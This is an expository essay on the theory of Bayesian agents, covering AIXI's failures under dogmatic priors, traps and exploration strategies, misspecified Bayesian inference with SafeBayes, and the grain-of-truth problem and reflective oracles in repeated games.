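Sterkenburg first objects that calling a hypothesis simple adds nothing to calling it probable, because every probability distribution corresponds to a language in which likelier things have shorter descriptions. Someone convinced that a sequence will show a thousand 0s and then only 1s can use a language with a one-bit name for that sequence, which makes the hypothesis as simple as any can be.

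Universal mixtures are also less closely tied to short programs than they seem. The usual definition uses fair coin flips as its source of random bits, but Sterkenburg proved that other sources produce the same family of universal mixtures. For example, the mixture is still universal if the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, even though a program of seven 1s then has a probability of about 0.48 and the one-bit program "0" has a probability of 0.1.

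These mixtures converge on the truth because of domination, which does not require giving simpler hypotheses larger weights. The theory's explanation for why its predictors succeed therefore does not rely on Occam's razor.

A supporter can correctly reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. The weights add up to at most one, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight above one thousandth, and in any language sufficiently long programs must get very little weight. But the decline can start at any length, so a prior can still favor billion-bit programs over short ones. The constraint also doesn't settle which of two particular theories deserves more belief, which is what scientists want Occam's razor for.

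The supporters' case also has an empirical version. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random settings tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. They suggested that this resembles Solomonoff induction and could help explain why such networks generalise so well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison with Solomonoff adds little. In his view, the networks have one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits. That seems right. If Occam's razor has served science well, its success is evidence that the world is simple in the languages scientists use, and a different world could have been complicated in all of them.

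### A language in which no action matters

AIXI may never correct a mistaken belief about an action it doesn't take, so a poorly chosen description language can mislead it permanently. Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that make it misbehave.

The indifference prior is for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose the agent has two buttons, 0 and 1. The prior comes from a machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two buttons at that step before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the choice on unchanged. Every setting of the extra bits has the same length, so all settings get equal weight.

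One example is a world that lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 and 0 for pressing button 0. On the new machine, this world has eight equally weighted versions, because each of the three steps has its own swap bit. When the agent presses button 1 and is rewarded, that rules out four versions. The remaining four are still evenly split over which button will be rewarded next. The same is true of every other world, so all policies have the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

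This machine is hard to take seriously as a language because it has no program of m bits or fewer and must be designed for one particular lifespan. If the agent lives for a million steps, the translator back to the ordinary machine is a million bits long. A predictor with a constant that large might also learn nothing in a million steps.

### A threat that experience never tests

The dogmatic prior needs a far smaller constant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with more weight on earlier ones, so values also lie between 0 and 1. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", and let ξ be any universal mixture. Define an environment ν that gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, every reward is 0 forever,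 which Leike and Hutter call "hell".

The dogmatic mixture combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

It still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is a universal mixture like any other. (The weights may add up to less than one.)

Let ε be 0.1. The threat ν then starts with a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture ξ with 0.05. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Suppose the agent has always pressed the left button and is now considering the right one. If ν is true, it will get nothing from then on. If ξ is right, it will get at most 1. So the value of departing is at most

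(1/1.1) · 0 + (0.1/1.1) · 1 ≈ 0.091

Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, because the two are identical as long as the agent follows π. Whenever that value is above 0.1, following π is better than deviating. If the left button gives an average reward of 0.2, AIXI will press it forever, even if the right button would have given a reward of 1 every time.

More experience doesn't help, because ν and ξ give equal probabilities to everything that happens along π. Updating therefore leaves the odds between them at ten to one, even after a million steps. A single press of the right button followed by any reward above zero would reduce the weight of the threat to zero, but AIXI never presses it because, given its belief in the threat, staying is the correct decision.

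AIXI leaves π only when it expects so little from it that it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent goes on earning 1/3, while an agent that guessed at random would earn 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues use the same prior as their main example of how AIXI can fail to converge on optimal action. (A badly chosen machine can also mislead an agent that predicts its own actions, which is a separate problem.)

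This machine is arguably as artificial as U_bad. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural and hope their results will help people recognise better machines. But a rule that demands short translators wouldn't exclude it. By their formula, the translator from the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one takes only four bits when ε is 0.1. The translator in the other direction is about as long as the combined descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, so it is short if π is simple. The same change of prior would add less than five bits to a predictor's total log loss.

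The odds don't need to be as extreme as ten to one, either, if the agent is already doing fairly well. Suppose its present policy is worth 0.8, the best alternative is worth 1, and the prior puts an unfounded 30% on a hell for any agent that leaves its present policy. Leaving then has an expected value of 0.7, so the agent stays, and the 30% never changes.

### Intelligence and optimality relative to a machine

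Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence by how well an agent does across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in environment ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises this sum. *From AGI to ASI* notes that no agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

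The dogmatic prior shows how much an agent's score depends on the choice of universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with one universal prior can score as close as you like to the minimum when the score is weighted by another. They also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores as close as you like to the maximum.

Anyone who knows a given AIXI's first action can construct a mixture that makes it look stupid. The mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. All other environments share the remaining 0.001. The mixture is still universal, but under it this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

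*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with Kolmogorov complexity, which changes only by a bounded amount from one machine to another. The Legg–Hutter measure has no comparable bound, except for scores near zero, where the bound means little. For a predictor, the 100-bit translator adds up to 100 bits to a total loss that may grow without limit. For an agent, it can shrink an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, and that weight multiplies a value that can never exceed 1. A policy that scores 0.9 on one machine is therefore guaranteed a score of only about 7 · 10⁻³¹ on the other.

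Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action, so Hutter's result doesn't protect AIXI from a bad choice of language. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 forever to one that doesn't. The second policy does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment.

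### Traps

The dogmatic agent fears a hell that may not exist. Some worlds do contain one, though, and then even the best possible agent may have no way of learning safely. A trap is a situation that an agent cannot leave once an action has led into it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff, and it explains the difficulty with a pair of worlds. With rewards of 0 and 1, they look like this:

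| | First action A | First action B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |
| World 2 | 1 forever | 0 forever |

The agent has seen nothing when it makes its choice, so it takes action A with the same probability p in both worlds. If the run lasts T steps, its expected regret, compared with the best policy for the world it is in, is pT in world 1 and (1 − p)T in world 2. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. Over 1,000 steps, that is at least 500, regardless of the agent's intelligence or computing power.

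Prior knowledge helps only if it is correct. An agent that puts 90% on world 1 will choose B. If it is in world 2, it will learn this with certainty from the first reward but won't be able to use the information.

The class of all computable environments contains both worlds, so no agent can be guaranteed low regret across that class. In prediction, by contrast, the regret bound always holds.

Social mistakes can be traps, just as physical hazards can. Other agents have memories, and a person you have betrayed may never trust you again, so a world with other people in it is hard to reset. Theorists often rule traps out by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter mention a favourable result of this kind, in which the best Bayesian policy converges on optimal behaviour if the agent can fully observe the state of its world, never gets permanently stuck,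 and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Without such an assumption, even finding an approximately optimal plan becomes computationally intractable.

Learning can be slow even in an environment without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal that gives a reward once the agent has typed the right password and makes the agent start again after a wrong one. No mistake is irreversible, but if the password is 20 random bits long, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average. A predictor that watched someone else type the password repeatedly would lose about 20 bits learning it.

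### Remedies and what they assume

The dogmatic agent never tries anything else, so the obvious remedy is to make it explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013 with an extra exploration component. For any universal machine and in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero on average over time.

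An agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the standard compares its value only with the best value still attainable. If every action in the trap earns 0, both values are 0 and there is no gap between them. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Added exploration is therefore a good way to correct false beliefs that an action is dangerous, but only if no untried action is fatal.

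Optimism, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied in 2012, is a more selective way to explore. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its observations. The dogmatic threat does not deter it, because other hypotheses predict a high reward for leaving π. Either the reward arrives, or the agent learns that the hypothesis was false and moves on to the next. This works only with a limited list of hypotheses. If the list includes every computable world, there is always another one in which the next untried action leads to paradise. In the pair of worlds above, the optimist finds both actions promising, picks one, and discovers a wrong choice too late to undo it.

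With Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates its weights and draws again. Consider the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that every hypothesis in the ordinary mixture recommends leaving π. Each draw then has a one-in-eleven chance of leading the agent to test the threat. The chance of at least one test is 61% within ten draws and 99% within fifty.

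The same persistence is dangerous when the threat is real. An agent might give a 5% weight to the hypothesis that a certain mushroom cures all diseases and 95% to the hypothesis that it is deadly. A Bayesian agent that weighed the outcomes would leave it alone. A Thompson sampler has a 5% chance of eating it each round, and a 64% chance of eating it within twenty rounds if the weights stay the same. The weights may change, because the agent might find other evidence that the mushroom is poisonous. Thompson sampling relies on such evidence turning up in time or on mistakes being survivable.

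A safe baseline policy is behaviour already known to avoid most traps. The agent follows it, studies what happens, and departs from it only in ways that its observations suggest are safe. Once the agent understands one layer of the world, it can explore the next. Something like this may have happened in human history, as evolution gave people cautious instincts and people taught their children what they had learned.

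Some features of our world favour this approach. Its laws seem to be the same everywhere, most effects of an action fade with distance, and a small experiment often shows what a large one would do. But the approach assumes that an agent can detect dangers while it is still safe, which is not always possible. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and we cannot learn about nuclear war by trial and error. The approach also needs a good baseline, because an agent that keeps to a poor one for fear of the alternatives is in the same position as the dogmatic agent.

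The last remedy is a protected learning phase, in which an operator temporarily overrides the agent's controls and makes it take many different actions, including some it would never have chosen. One forced press of the right button, followed by a reward, would cure the dogmatic agent. But the operator has to know which actions are safe to force, so this remedy relies on someone else's knowledge of the world.

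The operator must also know when to stop training. No training phase can test a hypothesis that agrees with the truth about everything the agent could experience during training but adds that wonderful things will happen if someone destroys the sun. In a similar variant of the dogmatic threat, leaving π is harmless for the first million steps and leads to hell afterwards. Specifying when the change happens takes a few dozen bits at most, so on the dogmatic machine this variant can be nearly as simple as the original. A training phase that ends before the change leaves the variant's weight unchanged.

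## What Bayesian learning does when the true world is not among the hypotheses

A poor description language can give the true world too little weight, and Emmy's prior may give it none, because she has no room to store it. Like the coin-watcher with the bent coin, she then has only false hypotheses, and what matters is which one she ends up believing and how much that belief harms her.

### Why the truth doesn't fit

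Suppose a toy world consists of 30 bits, ten of which make up Emmy's memory. The world can be in 2³⁰ states, about a billion, but her memory can be in only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each state of her memory stands for one state of the world, she can represent about one world state in a million. Adding memory within this world doesn't solve the problem, because the added memory is also part of the world. Even with 29 of the 30 bits, she could represent only half the states. A Bayesian also needs memory for more than one hypothesis and for the hypotheses' weights.

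This count has an exception, because a huge world may have a short description if simple laws produced it from a simple beginning. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws and starting conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. But to update on an observation, a Bayesian needs the probability that each hypothesis assigned to it. Even if Emmy has the true laws in memory, she can't compare them with rival hypotheses if she can't calculate what the true laws predict.

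In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define an agent so that it is always smaller than its world. Their worlds are computations like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of this kind of world. They prove that the patch's size limits the agent's capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer can in principle keep enlarging the agent until it is bigger than its environment.

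Their work belongs to research on what Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta. According to the research institute Amii's notice of the talk, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the best policy. Such an agent should keep adjusting a rough solution to its current circumstances rather than expect to reach a final one. Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of this, but only for a goal they designed, which rewards behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's past. An agent with that goal does worse if it ever stops learning.

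Limited memory can also force an agent to ignore most possibilities. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a series of ever larger problems in which the agent's memory grows no faster than the number of possible states of the world. Whatever rule the agent uses to update its memory, in the long run it almost never takes most of the available actions, even when the true state calls for them, so in effect it ignores almost all the states.

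*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation could act well in the real world without further learning. But more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to explain. The thesis leaves the question open. The bit-counting argument holds either way, because even the best representation that fits inside an agent is a summary.

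### Belief settles on the nearest falsehood

The standard result about Bayesian learning without the truth is due to the statistician Robert Berk, who published it in 1966. It uses relative entropy, which measures how far a hypothesis q is from the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The relative entropy of a hypothesis q with respect to the true distribution p is the average extra log loss, in bits per observation, from predicting with q instead of p. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy.

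A coin shows why. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. Their relative entropies are

D(fair‖0.3) = ½ · log₂(0.5/0.3) + ½ · log₂(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.126

D(fair‖0.8) = ½ · log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ · log₂(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.322

The difference is about 0.196 bits. Each toss therefore shifts the odds towards 0.3 by an average factor of 2^0.196, or 1.15. If 100 tosses produce 50 heads, an agent that started with even odds favours 0.3 by about 800,000 to one. The starting weights matter little, since about 51 tosses would typically cancel initial odds of a thousand to one against 0.3.

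Luck still matters at this stage, because replacing one tail with a head changes the odds by a factor of more than nine. With 55 heads, the agent favours 0.3 by only 11 to one, and about one run in ten has the 57 or more heads needed to make 0.8 the favourite. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that 0.8 is the favourite is below one in ten thousand, and the typical odds in favour of 0.3 are about 10⁵⁹ to one.

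Learning has made this agent's predictions worse. Before the first toss, it averaged its two hypotheses and gave heads a 55% chance, which was nearly right. After 100 tosses, it typically gives heads a 30% chance, and more tosses will not correct this. The average of the two false hypotheses was closer to the truth than either one, but Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the individual hypothesis that better predicts the tosses, so the agent came to rely almost entirely on that hypothesis.

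### Belief that never settles

Now suppose the two hypotheses are that the fair coin lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Both are the same distance from the truth, about 0.085 bits. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. If the agent starts with even odds, they are always

2^(number of heads − number of tails)

The exponent is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability on each toss. Such a walk returns to zero infinitely often, but it also makes longer and longer excursions away from zero. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the odds favor one hypothesis by at least 1,000 to one. After 10,000 tosses, that chance is about 93%, and the odds have returned to even about 79 times on average. In the long run, the agent is therefore nearly always close to certain of one of the two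 false hypotheses, but it keeps switching between them.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss the same case with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They mention a conjecture by Yang that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident. When several trees fit the data equally badly, the method may still assign one of them a probability close to 1.

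### A regression that more hypotheses make worse

A Bayesian agent may fail to find the best hypothesis it has, even when there is a single best one. For richer classes, proofs that it will succeed need stronger conditions when the truth is outside the class than when it is inside. Grünwald and van Ommen showed by simulation that Bayesian learning can fail badly in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

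A linear model predicts a quantity y, such as a crop's yield, as a weighted sum of inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, plus random noise. The hypotheses in the main experiment used between 0 and 50 inputs, and all of them assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In the simulated data, y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. But each data point had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and y set to exactly zero. The remaining points had random inputs and noise with a variance of 1/20.

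The best hypothesis in the class uses the first four inputs with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the variances in the two cases. It is wrong only about where the noise occurs. The points at zero lie exactly on the line the agent is trying to find, so they should be harmless.

In a control experiment where the noise had a variance of 1/40 everywhere, Bayesian learning did very well. With the uneven noise, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis for roughly the first 100 data points. It favoured hypotheses with far too many inputs, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered only after many more observations.

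Allowing up to 100 inputs made no visible difference in the control experiment, but it delayed recovery much further when the noise was uneven. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with no limit on the number of inputs, the agent would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial problem. So the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which is all Sterkenburg thinks survives of Solomonoff's ideal, can harm an agent whose class lacks the truth, because each added false hypothesis gives the agent another way to go wrong.

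The regret bound still holds here. In fact, for about the first 100 points the mixture had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. It achieved this by averaging the hypotheses into a prediction unlike any of them, just as the coin agent's 55% beat both of its hypotheses. At the zero points, which are the easy half of the data, the average predicted y very precisely and gained a lot in log loss. On the other half it had the wrong line, so its squared error was bad, but it lost somewhat less in log loss than it had gained at the zero points.

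An agent could in principle notice this. By about the 90th point, the mixture led the best hypothesis by so much that the agent's own prior had put the probability of such a lead below one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen also prove, for simpler classes, that a Bayesian is nearly certain in advance that her weights will concentrate quickly. If the weights keep spreading out again, as they do each time the odds in the coin example return to even, she has reason to suspect that the truth is not among her hypotheses. She can't tell from either sign what to add, though.

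### Learning more slowly

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to weaken the effect of the data by means of a learning rate η between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (probability given to the data)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. With η = ½, the odds of 800,000 to one in the first coin example become about 900 to one.

The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate it. SafeBayes tries a range of values. For each one, it goes through the data in order and, at each point, calculates the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. It then chooses the η with the lowest total. Because the score is based on the losses of individual hypotheses, a mixture that predicts well only because it is unlike its members gets a bad score.

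SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian learning in the control experiment and far better with the uneven noise. With uneven noise, it needed about twice as many points as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy. No method could be expected to do much better, because half the points carried almost no information. In a variant of the experiment, SafeBayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4. The usual Bayesian method of choosing η, which favours the value that makes the observed data most probable, failed badly.

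These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that someone still has to check whether real data behave this way. When they moved the easy points slightly away from zero, the effect shrank but remained. They also recommend ordinary Bayesian learning to anyone who cares only about log loss.

A lower learning rate cannot supply a missing hypothesis, either. In the regression, the class contained the right line and the agent only had to avoid being drawn away from it, but the class in the first coin example contains nothing close to a fair coin. With η = 0.1, the agent would typically still give heads about a 40% chance after 100 tosses, but that would eventually fall to 30%. Some theorists would instead change the hypotheses, letting each one be a set of distributions.

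### Good prediction without good action

The regret bound on log loss still holds when the true world is not among the hypotheses, but Demski and Garrabrant list other guarantees that may fail. The agent's beliefs may oscillate forever. Its probabilities may be uncalibrated, as when the coin agent gives heads a 30% probability and heads comes up half the time. Its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

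Errors like these add little log loss but can lead to expensive decisions. Suppose the coin agent can sell tickets for 40 cents each that pay $1 if the next toss is heads. It thinks a ticket is worth 30 cents, so it expects to gain 10 cents per sale. A ticket is actually worth 50 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents per sale on average, and it never stops selling. If it had believed the 80% hypothesis, it would have refused to sell. That hypothesis is further from the truth in relative entropy, but it leads to the better decision here. Relative entropy measures average surprise and doesn't depend on the payoffs of the agent's decisions.

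A hypothesis can be wrong about causes and still predict as well as the truth. Suppose rain makes people carry umbrellas and also causes traffic jams, but Emmy has no concept of rain. She considers two hypotheses, that umbrellas cause jams and that jams cause people to carry umbrellas. With suitable probabilities, either one can exactly match how often umbrellas and jams occur, separately and together, so both predict these events as well as the true model does, as long as she only watches. If she bans umbrellas to clear the roads, the jams will continue. That refutes the first hypothesis and leaves her with the second, which is also false.

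The known guarantees about AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One is that AIXI gets the top score under its own prior, which is close to being its definition. The only other one Demski and Garrabrant mention is that a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling becomes optimal in the long run in any environment that a Turing machine with random bits could produce. They say it is unknown whether AIXI acts well in other environments.

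*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes an agent that never acts well because it lacks a hypothesis it needs. The agent runs a service station with room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step, so it takes two steps on average. Fast service always takes one step and costs 50 cents. The agent doesn't know that the arrival rate depends on the station's reputation, which is set by the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The best policy is to always use fast service. A new customer then arrives as soon as the last one leaves, and the station earns 50 cents per step.

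One of the agents they simulate starts with slow service, estimates the arrival rate from a long run of data, and assumes that this rate is fixed. Its estimate can be as accurate as you like, but it will never switch. To see why, let g be the average number of steps for which the station stands empty between customers. If g really were fixed, the earnings per step would be

slow: 1 / (2 + g)

fast: 0.5 / (1 + g)

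By this agent's formulas, slow service earns more than fast service for every g above zero. With g = 3, for example, slow service earns 20 cents per step and fast service earns 12.5. Forcing the agent to use fast service for a while would not correct it, though this would have corrected the dogmatic agent. The agent would see customers arriving faster and lower its estimate of g, but its formulas give a tie at g = 0, and at any higher value it would go back to slow service. The dogmatic agent had the truth among its hypotheses and never tested it, whereas this agent has no hypothesis in which its own service affects demand.

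A second agent occasionally tries fast service and measures whether its average reward rises. It doesn't switch either, because a few fast services hardly improve the station's reputation. Under slow service, the chance that twelve customers in a row are each served in one step is 1 in 4,096. If the agent chooses fast service 10% of the time, the chance is still only about 1 in 1,300.

The agent that succeeds has no model of arrivals. It records only whether a customer is present, and it keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each kind of service in that situation, with a bonus for options it has tried less often. In simulations, it eventually learned to earn more than the other two. Dong and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reach a certain level of competence in any environment. The time it needs depends on how many situations it distinguishes and on how long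 it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent. Its lasting loss per step is at most a constant multiple of the "distortion", which measures how much the agent loses by judging actions from a short summary of the history instead of the full history.

This is probably the kind of guarantee Emmy should hope for, because it depends on her size and not on the world's. But if her summary leaves out something important, the distortion is large and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee also requires the time needed to evaluate a policy to be finite, which is true only if the policy's average reward ends up the same after every possible history, including histories full of mistakes. A policy that usually earns high reward but earns none after falling off a cliff has no finite evaluation time, so traps are as much of a problem here as they were for agents whose hypotheses included the truth.

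## Worlds that contain the agent itself or agents like it

The agent at the service station had no hypothesis in which its own behaviour affected other people's. Emmy needs many such hypotheses because her world contains agents that watch her, predict her and act on their predictions. Her world also contains Emmy herself, so for a grain of truth, her hypothesis class must include agents as capable as she is. Such a class is hard to build because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

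### Two players who misjudge each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One of them, the matcher, wins $1 if the choices are the same, and the other, the mismatcher, wins $1 if they differ. Suppose that they play again and again, and that each assumes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, both will predict with Laplace's rule. The matcher then plays whichever side the mismatcher has played more often, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of the matcher's more frequent side. If both choose heads when the counts are tied, their moves are

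matcher: 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails, …

mismatcher: 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails, …

Neither player's moves resemble coin flips. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts all but three of the matcher's moves from the second to the 36th, but the mismatcher's class doesn't contain that rule, and the mismatcher's prediction slowly approaches 50%. Each player uses the strategy with the highest expected reward given its beliefs (its best response), and that strategy lies outside the other player's class.

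Adding "same as last time" to both classes wouldn't be enough, because players who considered that rule would choose their moves differently, and the classes might not contain their new behaviour. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors cover that class.

Some small classes have this property. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player is better off defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Consider the class of strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes its opponent uses one of these strategies, its best response is also in the class. Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat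 can have a reason to cooperate again after a defection, in ways that no strategy in the class allows.

### What a grain of truth would give

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993 and showed why a solution would be valuable. They considered players who repeat a known game forever, see every move, and always make a best response to their beliefs. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, their play eventually gets as close as you like to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs.

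The regret bound explains much of this. It limits a player's total loss from not knowing the others' strategies, so the player's predictions of their play become accurate. The player then best-responds to something very close to what the others actually do.

In matching pennies, if the players care about little beyond the next round, the only equilibrium is for both to randomise 50–50. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find it surprising that Bayesian players should reach this equilibrium, since a player who maximises expected reward never has to randomise and can pick either side when heads and tails are equally good.

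John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the theorem's condition is hard to meet. As Wyeth and colleagues state the result, in games like matching pennies no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class contains simple modifications of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
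- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see when the matcher's best response is a deterministic strategy s. The mismatcher's class contains the strategy "do the opposite of what s would do", because it is a simple modification of s. A matcher that learned to predict this opponent would start to win, but the opponent wins every round against s by construction. This is Putnam's diagonal argument with an opponent choosing the bits. Because of the third property, the players cannot avoid the argument by using only randomised strategies.

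Foster and Young (2001) found a similar obstacle in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*. They conclude that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players in some games cannot learn to predict one another even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

Suppose the matcher wins $1 for matching on tails and 1 + δ dollars for matching on heads, where δ is a small number drawn at random from a continuous range. If the matcher cares only about the next round, it is indifferent when it thinks the mismatcher will play heads with probability exactly 1/(2 + δ) (about 0.4975 for δ = 0.01). The matcher's possible histories can produce only countably many beliefs, so the chance that any of them equals this value is zero, and the matcher never randomises. If the mismatcher learned to predict the matcher, it would win every round,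 but the matcher would then notice and change its play, making the prediction wrong. Foster and Young describe this as a feedback loop that keeps the predicted probabilities well away from the true ones for a positive fraction of the time.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

If Emmy tries to predict another agent by running its program, and that agent tries to predict her the same way, each simulation must simulate the other and neither ever finishes. A device that reported the output of any program would not help, because someone could write a program that queries the device about that same program's output and then returns the opposite of what the device reports.

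In *Reflective Oracles*, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined a device that avoids the contradiction. (An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step.) *Reflective Oracles* (2015) allows programs that toss coins and consult the oracle themselves, and a question to the oracle works like this:

1. The question names a program T, an input x and a threshold p. It asks whether T, when it runs on x with access to the same oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than p.
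2. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
3. If the probability is less than p, the oracle must answer no.
4. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 exceeds 0.3, then return 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never return 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always return 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program has a 30% chance of returning 1. That probability equals the threshold, so rule 4 permits the oracle to randomise.

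The paradox disappears because the oracle's chance of answering yes can change gradually instead of jumping between 0 and 1. As that chance rises from 0 to 1, the program's chance of returning 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and must equal 0.3 at some point. A more general version of this argument proves that one oracle can answer all questions consistently.

A program might return 1 with probability 0.5, return 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise run forever without returning anything. The oracle can divide the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs in any way, so the probability it assigns to a 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. Its answers therefore don't show whether a program will stop. Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem in general.

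They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can produce estimates of its answers that eventually settle. Their program lists all possible questions and looks for a table that answers the first k of them to an accuracy of about 2^(−k). It can check in finite time whether a table already contains a contradiction. If not, the program extends the table to the next question with finer accuracy, and if no extension works, it goes back and tries another table. It has to go back only finitely many times at each stage, so every answer settles. As with Solomonoff's mixture, though, Putnam's argument applies to an agent that stops the calculation and acts on the result.

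### A class that contains its own best responses

With a reflective oracle, a program can find out how another program is likely to behave without simulating it. It queries the oracle on whether the other program's probability of outputting 1 is above a half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval about a thousandth wide.

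A player can use the same device to choose a move. Leike and colleagues construct a program that returns 1 with probability

½ · (value of heads − value of tails + 1)

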